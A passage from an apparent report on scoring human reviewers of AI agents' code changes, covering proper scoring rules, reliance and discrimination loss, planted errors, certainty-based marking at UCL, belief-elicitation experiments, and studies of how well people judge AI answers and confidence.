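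Subtracting a fixed amount does not change the best report or the ranking of these reviewers, but a score of 0 now means the reviewer did no better than they would have without looking. This helps most when reviewers check different agents. A score of 0.60 on an agent that is right 80 percent of the time is 0.24 above the fixed policy's score for that agent, while a score of 0.85 on an agent that is right 95 percent of the time is only 0.04 above.

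Guo and colleagues build a fuller comparison on this idea. They treat the person's own judgement and the AI's recommendation as two sources of advice, and define four levels of expected payoff:

- The baseline is the better of two fixed policies, always following the AI or always following the person's own judgement.
- The rational benchmark is what someone would earn by choosing the better source in every case, given the information available at the time.
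- The mis-reliant benchmark is the most anyone could earn while following the AI exactly as often as the real person did when the two sources disagreed.
- Behavioural performance is what the real person earned.

The reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, is the gap between the rational and mis-reliant benchmarks. The discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases, is the gap between the mis-reliant benchmark and the person's actual performance. Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the gap between the baseline and the rational benchmark, which is the most that combining the two sources could add.

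Suppose the agent recommends merging all 100 changes, and the careful reviewer's own check gives a different result for nine of them. Three of the nine fail a test, and all three are faulty. The other six only look odd, and one of them is faulty. Each correct decision earns a point.

Always following the agent earns 95 points and always following the reviewer's check earns 94, so the baseline is 95. A rational reviewer would block the three changes that fail a test and merge the six odd ones, for 98 points. Combining the two sources could therefore add 3 points.

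The careful reviewer blocks all nine and earns 94. That is the best possible score for someone who sides against the agent in every disagreement, so the whole shortfall of 4 points is reliance loss, or 1.33 after dividing by 3. A colleague with the same information follows the agent in six of the nine disagreements, which is the ideal number, but merges two changes that fail a test and blocks two odd ones that are sound. The colleague also earns 94, and this time the whole shortfall is discrimination loss. The careful reviewer should trust the agent more on odd-looking code, and the colleague should pay attention to the tests.

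The rational reviewer merges all six odd changes, including the faulty one, because five of the six are sound. On the usual grid of four outcomes, merging the faulty change counts as over-reliance. It doesn't under Guo and colleagues' definition, which is following the AI more often than a rational person would. They cite a similar distinction by Fok and Weld between grading a person's strategy and grading the outcome.

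But the verdict depends on how bad each kind of error is. If missing a fault is ten times as bad as wrongly blocking a change, a one-in-six chance of a fault is too high to accept. A rational reviewer would then block all nine changes, so the careful reviewer's behaviour involves no loss.

Guo and colleagues reanalysed three published experiments. In one, people answered law school admission test questions with an AI's help, and the original researchers suspected that explanations made people over-rely on it. People did follow the AI more often than they should have, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss in performance came from following it on the wrong questions. In another experiment, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better at this than they were that the rational benchmark was barely above the baseline, meaning even a perfect overseer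 would have added almost nothing. The experiment therefore couldn't show much about oversight.

The rational benchmark is hard to estimate when no two cases are alike, as with code. If every code change is treated as its own type, the calculation effectively uses hindsight and sets the benchmark too high. Guo and colleagues therefore also calculate a lower estimate by grouping similar cases. The method also needs the person's own judgement from before they see the AI's, which code review rarely provides.

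### Five faulty changes are too few

All of these remedies depend heavily on the faulty changes, and the example has only five. The careful reviewer caught four, or 80 percent. The exact 95 percent confidence interval for that rate runs from 28 to 99.5 percent, so the reviewer might miss most faults or almost none. Even if the results on sound changes were known perfectly, the balanced average of 0.45 could range from 0.14 to 0.57. Missing one more fault would lower the balanced average by 0.12, ten times as much as it would lower the ordinary linear average.

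To estimate an 80 percent catch rate to within 10 percentage points, a lead needs about 62 faulty changes. If one change in 20 is faulty, the reviewer has to check about 1,240 changes, which is almost a year's work at five a day. Telling a reviewer who catches 80 percent of faults from one who catches 60 percent takes even longer, because each has to review about 80 faulty changes.

Teams that automate most of their work have few human verdicts to score. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's AI monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week and that people review about 50 of them. These cases have passed through filters, so the agent's overall error rate is a poor guide to the share of real problems among them. A lead should calculate the base rate, and the score of any fixed policy, from the cases that people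 judge.

Reweighting a score can't make up for having too few relevant cases. Lerch and colleagues compared statistical tests in simulations where only about five observations were expected to fall in the region of interest. Scoring rules that put all their weight on that region identified the correct forecast no better than the ordinary logarithmic score, and did much worse for the most extreme regions.

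### Planting known errors

One way to collect more faulty cases is to record faults that surface after approval. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that companies track defects found later in AI-generated work, how severe they are, how long they took to find and what kind of human review the work had received. This uses real errors, but a fault that nobody notices counts as a correct approval, and recent work will look better than it is because there has been less time to find its faults.

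Planting errors is faster. Suppose the lead adds 20 faulty changes to the original 100 and the careful reviewer keeps the same catch rate. On the quadratic score, the reviewer who approves everything falls from 0.80 to 0.17, while the careful reviewer gets 0.64. The interval for the catch rate narrows to 59–93 percent. The reviewer who approves everything still leads on the linear score, 0.58 to 0.50, so planting errors at this rate works only with a proper score.

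Every case now counts equally, so reviewers have no reason to distort their reports. But their percentages apply to a queue with more faults than usual. The odds that a change is sound are 95 to 25 in the test and 95 to 5 in normal work, so a lead should multiply a reviewer's odds by 5 before using them in normal work. For example, 80 percent confidence that a change is sound becomes 95 percent. This assumes that the planted faults are as hard to spot as real ones and that reviewers know roughly how many there are.

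Two studies of AI systems that review scientific papers show what a good test design needs. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71 and the worst caught 30. All seven errors that no system caught were omissions, which Litvak had made by deleting information. A test that doesn't include missing checks among its planted bugs could therefore overstate how well a code reviewer performs. Litvak didn't measure false alarms, so a system that objected to every sentence might have scored very well. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) includes a clean copy of each paper to catch false alarms. It also spreads 12 errors over three other copies, because a paper full of mistakes would be unrealistic.

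Planting errors can also change the behaviour the lead wants to measure in human reviewers, because people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7 percent of targets when half the images contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent did. A test in which half the changes are faulty may therefore overstate the share of faults a reviewer catches in a normal week.

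Airport screening systems already plant targets by projecting fake weapons into X-ray images of real bags, and they tell the screener afterwards. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested the idea on 102 students who searched for a letter T among Ls. A T appeared in one in ten ordinary trials. Mixing in 50 extra trials that always contained a T, with feedback after each, helped people find more Ts in the ordinary trials, and false alarms stayed below 2.2 percent. In a later experiment with two kinds of target, the benefit for each kind depended on how often the planted targets were of that kind. Becker and colleagues conclude that planted targets work by making their kind of target seem more common.

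If code review works similarly, planted billing bugs would make reviewers better at finding billing bugs but do little to help them find security holes. Other evidence on planting is less encouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes that, in earlier work, bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped people find rare targets but also raised false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve cancer detection over having two people read each scan.

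Regulators have started to suggest similar tests for people who check automated decisions. ICO's *Human review*, guidance from the British data protection regulator, lists "mystery shopping" as an option, in which an organisation gives reviewers misleading information to see whether their input is meaningful. For code, the lead would need to stop planted faults from being merged, plant them rarely enough that reviewers don't start treating every change as a test, and vary the kinds of fault. At one planted fault for every 20 real changes, a reviewer who checks five changes a day would see about 60 planted faults a year, roughly the number needed for a usable estimate of the catch rate.

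## Evidence from examinations and paid belief reports

The medical school at University College London (UCL) has the longest practical record of scoring people on correctness and confidence together. UCL introduced certainty-based marking for self-tests in 1994 and has used it in parts of its medical exams since 2001. Moodle offers the same scheme, which has three certainty levels and deducts 6 marks for a wrong answer at the highest level.

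In *Confidence-Based Marking*, Gardner-Medwin explains that the method was motivated by students' habits under ordinary marking. Strong students could get most answers right from superficial associations, so they had little reason to think hard. Weaker students imitated them by rote learning.

### Seventeen medical exams

Gardner-Medwin (2006), in *Analysis of exams using certainty-based marking*, studied 17 first- and second-year exams, each with 250 to 300 true-or-false questions and more than 300 students. The students had practised with the scheme and received detailed feedback.

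One way to check an exam's reliability is to correlate students' results on the odd-numbered questions with their results on the even-numbered ones. This correlation was 0.814 for the number of right answers and 0.859 for certainty-based marks. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently the questions rank students, was also higher for certainty-based marks, at 0.924 compared with 0.887.

This increase in reliability is about the gain expected from adding 55 percent more questions. If reliability is *r*, the ratio of real differences between students to noise is *r*/(1 − *r*), which grows in proportion to the number of questions. Here the ratio rose from 7.8 to 12.2.

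But a more reliable score can still measure the wrong thing. If some students are bolder than others regardless of what they know, their boldness will affect odd and even questions alike and make the marks more consistent. A better test is whether certainty-based marks on one half of the exam predict the number of right answers on the other half better than the number of right answers on the first half does. They did, slightly, with a correlation of 0.829 against 0.814.

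In *Optimisation of certainty-based assessment scores*, Gardner-Medwin (2013) reanalysed the 17 exams with a modified score. Its power to predict the same score on the other half was 57 percent higher than for plain accuracy, but its power to predict plain accuracy was only 16 percent higher. Much of the gain must therefore come from something other than knowing more right answers. This could be temperament or skill at judging one's own knowledge, and the scheme is meant to reward only the skill.

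The gains were largest among the bottom third of each class, where examiners decide who passes. There, the correlation between the two halves rose from 0.428 to 0.560.

Most students were also reasonably well calibrated: their share of right answers at each confidence level fell in the range where that level earns the most marks. To see how much the others lost, Gardner-Medwin re-marked their papers as if they had chosen the best level for each group of answers. Scores rose by more than 2 percent on 18 percent of papers because of underconfidence, and on only 3.1 percent because of overconfidence.

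The reliability figures for 2006 include these corrections, so they apply to a score that is lenient on poor calibration. The corrections may be fair to students, but a team lead who wants to detect overconfident reviewers shouldn't use them.

### Temperament, gender and extra work

Gardner-Medwin found that women and men were right about equally often at each certainty level, which bears on teachers' common objection that the scheme favours bold students over cautious ones and may therefore disadvantage women. The comparison covered 190 women and 141 men, who had answered an average of 1,005 questions in voluntary exercises and 500 in exams. The difference between women and men was not statistically significant in either setting, and both were more cautious in exams. The relationship between certainty-based marks and the percentage of right answers was also nearly identical across ethnic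 groups.

These students were well practised, and Gardner-Medwin accepts that differences could appear when people first use the scheme, but argues that underconfidence is a real handicap for a doctor and that feedback helps students correct it. This is a good argument for using the scheme in training, but a weaker one for using it in an exam that decides who passes. Gardner-Medwin partly concedes this by including corrections meant to stop anyone failing through poor calibration alone.

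Gardner-Medwin argues that a lucky guess isn't knowledge and that a firm misconception is worse than admitted ignorance, in reply to others who say that only right answers should count. The same is true of code review, where a confident wrong approval discourages people from checking the code again.

The scheme also adds a second decision to every question. In a 1998 evaluation, 67 percent of students called it useful or very useful, and one said that it "stops you making rush answers". Gardner-Medwin keeps the extra work down by using only three levels, and criticises a five-level scheme with marks from 100 to −120 because students can't easily remember it.

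A scheme can also be too simple. In one rival version, students choose a confidence level of 1, 2 or 3, gain that many marks for a right answer and lose the same number for a wrong one. This is the linear signed score with three levels. Gardner-Medwin points out that the best strategy is always to choose level 3 or leave the question blank. Students who followed their teachers' advice to use the lower levels would lose marks to classmates who ignored it.

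Gardner-Medwin and Curtin, in *Certainty-based marking at UCL and Imperial College*, report that students tended to be overconfident on multiple-choice questions, which they had practised less. The lack of practice may explain this, but students may also be rightly sure about the options they have ruled out and then too sure about choosing between the two that remain. A reviewer who has ruled out the obvious bugs could easily make the same mistake.

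### Marks that look too low

Moodle supports the scheme, so many teachers could use it, but few seem to. By 2006, students at more than 30 British universities had used UCL's online version, yet Gardner-Medwin and Curtin found that staff elsewhere were slow to adopt it.

Students dislike how low the marks look. Someone who gets 80 percent of answers right typically averages 1.5 marks out of 3, or 50 percent. Gardner-Medwin therefore proposed reporting ordinary accuracy plus a bonus, which is the modified score in the 2013 analysis. In Moodle's example, a student who is right 80 percent of the time could average 1.2 marks by choosing the same suitable confidence level for every answer. A student who averages 1.5 has gained 0.3 marks by separating reliable answers from doubtful ones. Multiplying this gain by 10 percent gives a bonus of 3 percentage points, for a final mark of 83 percent.

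Bonuses were typically 2 to 5 points in the exams but often negative in online self-tests, where students were still confident about things they had misunderstood.

A team lead could do the same with the quadratic signed score by subtracting (2*a* − 1)², which is what a reviewer with accuracy *a* would have scored by always stating *a* as their confidence. Reviewers A, B and C, who were each right 70 percent of the time, would get confidence bonuses of 0.275, −0.25 and 0. Reporting B's 70 percent accuracy and negative confidence bonus separately describes B's problem more clearly than reporting an average score of −0.09.

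Moodle also advises teachers to use the scheme only for questions with a single answer, because one certainty level can't describe several answers. A code change that fixes two bugs has the same problem, so it needs two verdicts.

### Paying for honest probabilities

Exams can't show directly whether students report their confidence honestly, because nobody knows what each student believed. In laboratory experiments, economists can tell people the true probability and see whether they report it.

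Suppose a quadratic rule pays $10 minus $10 times the squared error. Someone who says "80 percent" gets $9.60 if right and $3.60 if wrong, while someone who says "50 percent" gets $7.50 either way. A person who is 80 percent sure earns $8.40 on average by saying so, more than with any other report. But a person who dislikes risk may report a number closer to 50 percent, accepting a lower average payment in return for a higher one when wrong.

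For example, suppose someone values money by its square root, so that four times as much money is only twice as valuable to them. If they are 80 percent sure, their best report is about 74 percent. An extra dollar is worth more to them when they are wrong and have less money, so they move their report towards 50 percent to get more in that case.

*The Binarized Scoring Rule* (Hossain and Okui, 2013) avoids this by paying in chances of winning a fixed prize. The person wins if their squared error is smaller than a random number between 0 and 1. Someone who says "80 percent" has a squared error of 0.04 if right and 0.64 if wrong, so their chance of winning is 96 or 36 percent. They either win the prize or don't, so a cautious person has no safer middle payment to choose. Anyone who wants the best overall chance of the prize should report honestly, whatever they think about risk.

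Hossain and Okui found that people's reports were closer to the truth with this method than with quadratic payments. Erkal, Gangadharan and Koh (2020), in *Replication*, confirmed the result using separate groups for the two methods.

### When explaining the incentives backfires

Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested lottery payments with an $8 prize on students in Pittsburgh. In each of ten rounds, a computer picked a red or blue urn. Participants learned the chance that it was red, such as 8 in 10, and then reported that chance on a slider, so they only had to repeat a number they had just seen.

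Danz and colleagues told all participants that honest reports gave the best chance of winning. They then gave groups of about 60 people different amounts of further detail.

| Further information | False reports | False reports when the true chance was not 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Exact chances of winning for each report | 41.5% | 52.8% |
| Exact chances and a calculator | 32.5% | 39.8% |
| A short description of the rule | 24.5% | 27.8% |
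| None | 21.7% | 20.3% |

Explaining the incentives in full nearly doubled the rate of false reports, and most of the extra ones were closer to 50 percent than the truth was. In another group, where people saw their chances of winning only after each round, the rate of false reports rose from 21.7 percent in the first two rounds to 34.2 percent in the last two.

Suppose the true chance of red is 80 percent. Reporting 70 instead of 80 raises the chance of winning from 36 to 51 percent if the urn is blue, and lowers it only from 96 to 91 percent if the urn is red. This makes moving toward 50 percent tempting to anyone who forgets that red is four times as likely as blue. The overall chance of winning falls only from 84 to 83 percent, so people lose little by making this mistake.

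Risk aversion doesn't seem to explain the result, because people's attitudes to risk didn't predict their false reports. When Danz and colleagues offered 162 other people the same pairs of chances without asking them to report a probability, most didn't choose the best pair. Explaining the incentives also raised false reports under ordinary quadratic payments, from 25.6 to 39.2 percent when the true chance was not 50 percent.

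These distortions can change a study's conclusions. In another experiment, Danz and colleagues asked 142 students how likely they were to win an adding contest. Without details of the incentives, men rated their chances 15 points higher than women who had performed equally well. With the details, the gap was 4 points and no longer statistically detectable. UCL's students also knew how their answers would be marked, so the lack of a gender gap there suggests that the scheme treats practised women and men alike, but not necessarily that they feel equally sure.

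### Later tests disagree

*Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* (Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa, 2025) reanalysed the original data and confirmed the pull towards 50 percent. *Rethinking Incentive Compatibility* (Sun, 2022) found that explaining the incentives also increased false reports under a different method, probability matching. *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2024), a review of such tests, concludes that the incentives in the most popular methods discourage honesty.

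Healy and Kagel, in *Testing Elicitation Mechanisms via Team Chat*, got a different result with students in Ohio. When a jar held 12 red marbles out of 20, 96.6 percent of people who saw the lottery incentives correctly reported 60 percent, compared with 92.1 percent of those who didn't. For a coin toss, the figures were 84.8 and 93.7 percent. Healy and Kagel also had pairs of students agree on answers by text chat so the researchers could read their reasoning. Of the 61 pairs paid by lottery, only 8 reported something other than what they had said they believed.

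Healy and Kagel suspect that the Pittsburgh screen caused much of the trouble. It used a clickable slider, which makes exact answers harder to give than typing does, and it showed payment details that changed with every report. When they ran a larger version online, the results depended on the screen's design.

They also tried a linear rule, under which the best strategy is to claim certainty whenever you are more than 50 percent sure. In the jar question, reporting 60 percent gave a 52 percent chance of the prize, and reporting 100 percent gave a 60 percent chance. Yet 89.8 percent of people working alone still gave the honest answer. This is the best evidence in favour of the linear signed score, because it suggests that most people won't exaggerate just to improve their chance of a prize. But these people answered only a few questions, and nobody told them the best strategy. Reviewers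 who saw their scores every week would have longer to work it out, and one who did could tell the others.

Although the two teams disagree, their results point to similar practical advice. Healy and Kagel recommend explaining the rule once in the instructions, saying that honesty pays best, and leaving payment details off the screen where people answer. The short description used in Pittsburgh was similar and produced few false reports. Danz and colleagues are uneasy about relying on incentives that people don't fully understand, since a proper rule is meant to make people want to be honest.

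Paying people to report their beliefs honestly may not be worth the trouble. *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?* (190researchblog) describes a comparison by Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon in which paid methods did not always produce better data than simply asking. Earlier studies are split. Danz and colleagues cite several in which payment improved reports, while Healy and Kagel list one in which quadratic payments did no better than no payment.

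### Three ways to ask the same question

Massoni, Gajdos and Vergnaud (2014), in *Confidence measurement in the light of signal detection theory*, tested people's confidence in their own judgements. In Paris, 113 students saw two circles of dots for 0.7 seconds and said which had more. Each did this 100 times, giving their confidence in one of three ways:

- **Plain rating.** People chose a number from 0 to 100, and their pay depended only on their answers about the dots.
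- **Quadratic payment.** People chose from a list of paired payments, one for a right answer and one for a wrong answer. The list didn't mention probabilities.
- **Probability matching.** People held a ticket worth 10 cents if their answer was right. They stated the lowest chance of winning 10 cents for which they would swap it. The computer then drew a chance at random, and made the swap if it was higher than the one they had stated.

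People do best by reporting their true confidence under probability matching, because a false report can cause a bad swap or prevent a good one. Someone who is 70 percent sure but reports 90 percent would keep the ticket even when the computer offers an 80 percent chance of winning.

If the computer draws evenly between 0 and 100 percent, a person who believes *p* and states *r* has an overall chance of winning of

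(1 + *p*²)/2 − (*r* − *p*)²/2.

The loss from a false report is again the square of its distance from the truth, though half as large as under Hossain and Okui's method. In theory, then, matching and quadratic payments encourage honesty in much the same way. People's answers were very different:

| Method | Reports of 50% | Reports of 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Plain rating | 7.5% | 25.0% |
| Quadratic payment | 25.5% | 39.8% |
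| Probability matching | 3.8% | 22.6% |

Risk aversion could explain why so many people in the quadratic group reported 50 percent, but it can't explain the reports of 100 percent. Using signal detection theory, Massoni and colleagues estimated that people should have been certain in only about 18 percent of cases. They suggest that people struggled to translate confidence into payments. Across all three groups, answers given with 100 percent confidence were right 86.9 percent of the time.

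Massoni and colleagues recommend matching because its reports came closest to the predicted ones. Plain ratings clustered at 75, where the scale was set at the start. But all three methods separated right answers from wrong ones about equally well, with an area under the curve 0.06 to 0.07 below the predicted value in each group. A lead who only wants to know which verdicts to recheck could probably just ask for a percentage. The choice of method matters more when the percentages themselves need to be accurate.

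### Scores that people can understand

Greenberg (2018), in *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training*, argues that a training score should be easy to understand as well as reward honest reports of confidence. Greenberg designed an app in which people answer thousands of questions, state their confidence and immediately see how many points they gained or lost. In user tests, people found it confusing to gain points for a wrong answer or lose them for a right one. They also expected a pure guess to earn no points.

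Greenberg's rule for right-or-wrong questions meets these expectations by taking the logarithmic score, subtracting the score for a guess, and rescaling so that the best score is 10. With two options, a right answer at 80 percent confidence earns 6.9 points and a wrong one loses 13.4. The app doesn't accept more than 99 percent confidence, so the largest loss is 57.3 points. The rule is still proper for anyone whose true confidence is within the permitted range.

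Greenberg gives up properness only when people predict a number by giving a range, such as "between 10 and 100". The usual proper rules subtract points for the width of the range, so someone who admits ignorance by giving a huge range loses a huge number of points. People can lose points even when the range contains the answer. Greenberg's replacement always gives positive points when the range contains the answer, and gives the most when the answer is in the middle. Greenberg speculates that people learn faster if they can see at once whether they did well. This is plausible, but it is based on user tests and an analogy with animal training.

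A reviewer's yes-or-no verdict doesn't require this compromise, because the quadratic signed score is proper and already meets the app users' expectations. The linear score's remaining advantage is that people can calculate it in their heads. A short table of points at 60, 80 and 95 percent confidence would give reviewers most of that convenience without rewarding overconfidence.

### From students to reviewers

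A true-or-false question is quite like a reviewer's task, because the student judges a statement that someone else wrote. But examiners ask about material that students have studied, and they have an answer key. An agent's change is new, and the reviewer may be the only person who checks it. The agent may supply an explanation that sounds just as convincing when the change is wrong, whereas an exam question comes with no argument for either answer. Good calibration at UCL therefore shows that people can learn to judge their own knowledge, but it doesn't show that they can judge an agent's work equally well.

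The students also had far more practice than a reviewer would get. They answered 1,005 practice questions on average. A reviewer who checks five changes a day would take 40 working weeks to check that many, and would rarely learn immediately whether a verdict was right.

The gain in reliability also depends on the number of verdicts. If reviewers differed from one another as much as UCL's students did, and code changes were as comparable as exam questions, 30 verdicts would give a reliability of about 0.46 for plain accuracy and 0.57 for certainty-based marks, both too low to rank reviewers.

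The pull towards 50 percent seems more likely to carry over. Danz and colleagues also asked people to update their estimates after seeing balls drawn from the urn, so they had to work out the probability themselves. When the right answer was neither near 50 percent nor near certainty, people who saw the incentives gave an answer of exactly 50 percent in 11.6 percent of cases, compared with 2.9 percent of cases for people who didn't. A reviewer who sees the possible penalties while rating a change might hedge in the same way.

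Gardner-Medwin and Curtin warn that certainty-based marking gives an extra advantage to students who have seen a question before, because they have very good reason to be sure of their answers. A lead who repeatedly plants the same bugs would likewise reward reviewers for remembering them.

Gardner-Medwin and Curtin also describe clinical seminars at Imperial College where certainty levels corresponded to phrases such as "would be willing to proceed on this basis" and "need to confirm". These labels would suit code review, but they mix confidence with how serious a mistake would be, so a lead should ask for the percentage first and then ask separately for the decision.

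## Experiments on people judging AI answers and advice

Experiments suggest that people find it much harder to judge an AI's answers than their own, though the results depend on the task and on how researchers measure confidence.

### Judging an answer by its explanation

Like the billing reviewer, the 301 participants in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) had to estimate the probability that an AI was right. Each participant judged 40 answers, shown with the question and the language model's explanation. Some saw multiple-choice exam questions answered by GPT-3.5 or PaLM2, and others saw trivia questions answered by a small version of GPT-4o. They received a flat fee, and the published procedure mentions no feedback on their estimates.

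The researchers compared these estimates with the model's own confidence, the probability it assigns internally to its answer, which participants never saw. The table gives expected calibration error (ECE, lower is better) and then the area under the curve (AUC, where 0.5 is chance).

| Model that answered | The model's own confidence | People, ordinary explanations | People, matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|
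| GPT-3.5 | 0.10 / 0.75 | 0.26 / 0.59 | 0.15 / 0.69 |
| PaLM2 | 0.15 / 0.75 | 0.29 / 0.60 | 0.23 / 0.65 |
| GPT-4o (small) | 0.14 / 0.78 | 0.17 / 0.59 | 0.11 / 0.69 |

With ordinary explanations, people separated right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than chance. The models' internal probabilities separated them much better, so the explanations left out available information about which answers were doubtful. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic did not do detectably better.

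The paper reports no signed score, but its figures allow a rough estimate of the quadratic score. GPT-3.5 was right on 55 percent of the questions, so the accuracy term, (2*a* − 1)², is 0.01. An AUC of 0.59 implies a resolution of about 0.006 if the estimates follow bell curves, which adds 0.02. The squared calibration error is at least 0.264², and four times that, 0.28, is subtracted. The score is therefore about −0.25 or lower, whereas answering "50 percent" every time would have scored 0. The same calculation gives about −0.31 for PaLM2 and −0.02 for GPT-4o.

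The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence. The small GPT-4o got 63 percent of the chosen questions right, compared with 85 percent of a larger sample, so people who relied on their general experience of such models could have looked overconfident. But the choice of questions can't explain much of the overconfidence, because PaLM2 was about as accurate on the chosen questions (50 percent) as on the full set (51 percent), and people were at least as overconfident about its answers as about the other models'.

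Longer explanations made people more confident without helping them spot errors. In a second experiment, the AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for answers with only a phrase such as "I am not sure" and no explanation. The length of an agent's description of its change may similarly reassure reviewers.

People's estimates closely followed the wording of those short phrases, so Steyvers and colleagues tested the effect of matching the wording to the model's internal confidence. They did this after the fact, by keeping only the ratings where the two matched. The improvement, shown in the last column of the table, would raise the estimated quadratic scores to about 0.03, −0.13 and 0.11. The researchers chose the cut-offs between low, medium and high confidence that gave the best results on the same data, so the gain is probably overstated. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried for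 GPT-3.5, the AUC was 0.65 and the ECE was 0.20, both still better than with ordinary explanations.

Better estimates didn't lead to better answers. People in the multiple-choice groups also answered the questions themselves, and they chose the model's answer 82 percent of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33 percent of the time, while the model was right on 39 percent of those questions. A code reviewer is in a better position because they can block a doubtful change without knowing how to fix it.

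Steyvers and colleagues offer two guesses about why ordinary explanations sound too sure. Companies train models on people's preferences, and people prefer long, detailed explanations. A model also writes its explanation after committing to an answer, so the explanation may only justify that answer.

### Learning what an AI's confidence means

*Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) tested whether 200 people could learn how far to believe an AI's displayed confidence. On each of 50 trials, participants watched coloured dots for one second, then saw which colour an AI had picked as the more numerous and how confident it was. They judged whether the AI was correct, found out immediately whether they were right, and earned one cent if they were. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so the displayed confidence was the only useful clue. The AI was right half the time.

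Each participant saw one of four kinds of display. Participants gave only yes-or-no verdicts, so the linear scores below treat every verdict as certain and can't show whether participants knew which verdicts were doubtful.

| Displayed confidence | Accuracy, first 10 trials | Accuracy, last 10 trials | Linear score, first and last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% | 0.24, 0.72 |
| Shifted upwards | 55% | 87% | 0.10, 0.74 |
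| Shifted downwards | 62% | 88% | 0.24, 0.76 |
| Reversed (higher when wrong) | 42% | 69% | −0.16, 0.38 |

Li and Steyvers explain the learning with a simple model. A person converts the displayed confidence into a perceived chance that the AI is right:

log-odds of perceived chance = trust + weight × log-odds of displayed confidence

Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, so 50 percent becomes 0 and 80 percent becomes 1.39. At the start, average trust was 0.60 and the average weight was 0.69. A typical participant therefore interpreted a displayed 50 percent as about 65 percent, and a displayed 80 percent as about 83 percent.

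After each trial, the person adjusts trust and the weight in proportion to their surprise, which is the outcome (1 if the AI was right, 0 if wrong) minus the perceived chance that it was right. For example, if the display was 80 percent, the person perceived it as 83 percent, and the AI was wrong, the surprise is −0.83. At the learning rates estimated for the group with inflated confidence, trust then falls by 0.46 × 0.83 = 0.38 and the weight falls by 0.06, so the person perceives the next display of 80 percent as 75 percent. By the last trial, this group's trust had fallen to −1.9 and its weight had risen to about 2.8, so people perceived a display of 60 percent as about 32 percent.

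Reversed confidence was much harder to learn, because the weight had to become negative. In that group, 44 percent of people still judged at most 60 percent of the last 20 trials correctly. In each of the other groups, fewer than 15 percent did that badly.

Displayed confidence in this experiment separated right answers from wrong ones far more clearly than a real agent's would. Judging by the distributions the researchers used, a randomly chosen right answer had higher displayed confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 99.8 percent of the time, except in the reversed group. For the language models that Steyvers and colleagues studied, the figure was 75 to 78 percent. Even the "standard" display was badly calibrated, since answers shown with 60 percent confidence were right about 96 percent of the time.

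Participants also got immediate feedback, which code reviewers rarely get. The experiment shows that people can correct for an AI's consistent exaggeration, but they would probably do so more slowly at work.

### When the AI's confidence misleads

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. Participants answered alone and rated their confidence from 1 to 4. They then saw advice from a simulated AI, labelled with high, medium or low confidence, and could change both their answer and their rating. The AI was right on 10 puzzles.

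On eight puzzles, the label showed high confidence when the advice was right or low confidence when it was wrong, and accuracy rose by 20 percentage points after the advice. On seven puzzles, the label showed high confidence for wrong advice or low confidence for right advice, and accuracy rose by 2 percentage points. The advice on the other five puzzles was labelled medium confidence.

This compares two sets of puzzles rather than two AIs. Everyone saw both sets in the same order, so the puzzles may account for some of the difference. The high and low labels fitted only 8 times out of 15, barely better than a coin toss, so people had little chance to learn what the labels meant.

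Misleading labels also could not reduce accuracy much. In a pilot study, people working alone solved only about 26 percent of the puzzles, so someone who followed bad advice usually swapped one wrong answer for another. Bad advice could reduce a competent code reviewer's accuracy more, because the reviewer would get more answers right when working alone.

Most of the harm came from people ignoring good advice. Fregosi and colleagues compared how often people who started with a wrong answer rejected correct advice and how often they accepted it. The odds ratio was 0.54 when the label fitted and 6.29 when it was misleading, where 1 means both were equally common. For people who started with a right answer and received wrong advice, the corresponding ratio of giving up their answer to keeping it rose only from 0.14 to 0.46.

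Fregosi and colleagues also report a measure of appropriate reliance that takes confidence into account. It is the share of cases in which one of these things happens:

- The person's final answer is right although the AI is wrong.
- The person replaces a wrong answer with the AI's right one.
- Both are right from the start, and the person becomes more confident.
- Both are wrong, and the person keeps a wrong answer but becomes less confident.

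When the person and the AI agree, a case counts for more the more the person's confidence rises if both are right, or falls if both are wrong. The result was 0.47 with fitting labels and 0.25 with misleading ones. But when the two agree, the measure uses only the change in confidence, not its level. Someone who is already "totally confident" in a right answer can't become more confident when the AI agrees, so the case doesn't count as appropriate reliance. A signed score would give that person full marks. The published averages don't include people's confidence, so calculating a signed score requires the raw data, which the researchers have released.

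The finding seems to conflict with the experiments by Vodrahalli and colleagues, in which exaggerating an AI's confidence slightly improved people's accuracy. The results probably differ because exaggeration can leave right answers looking more certain than wrong ones, whereas a misleading label makes a wrong answer look more certain than a right one. Li and Steyvers found a similar contrast between shifted and reversed confidence.

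Advice can make people overconfident even when it is always wrong. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, chose questions that the AI would get wrong. People with access to its advice almost stopped saying "I don't know". They answered correctly about a third as often as people without it and were nearly twice as confident, which would lower their signed score. Rewarding right answers and penalising wrong ones made people consult the AI less and admit ignorance more, though they still admitted it far less than people without the AI.

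People's confidence also follows the AI's confidence when its advice is sometimes right. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, the AI's certainty accounted for about 12 percent of the variation in people's confidence, after allowing for other factors, while the correctness of its advice accounted for about 3 percent.

### Does an explanation help people catch errors?

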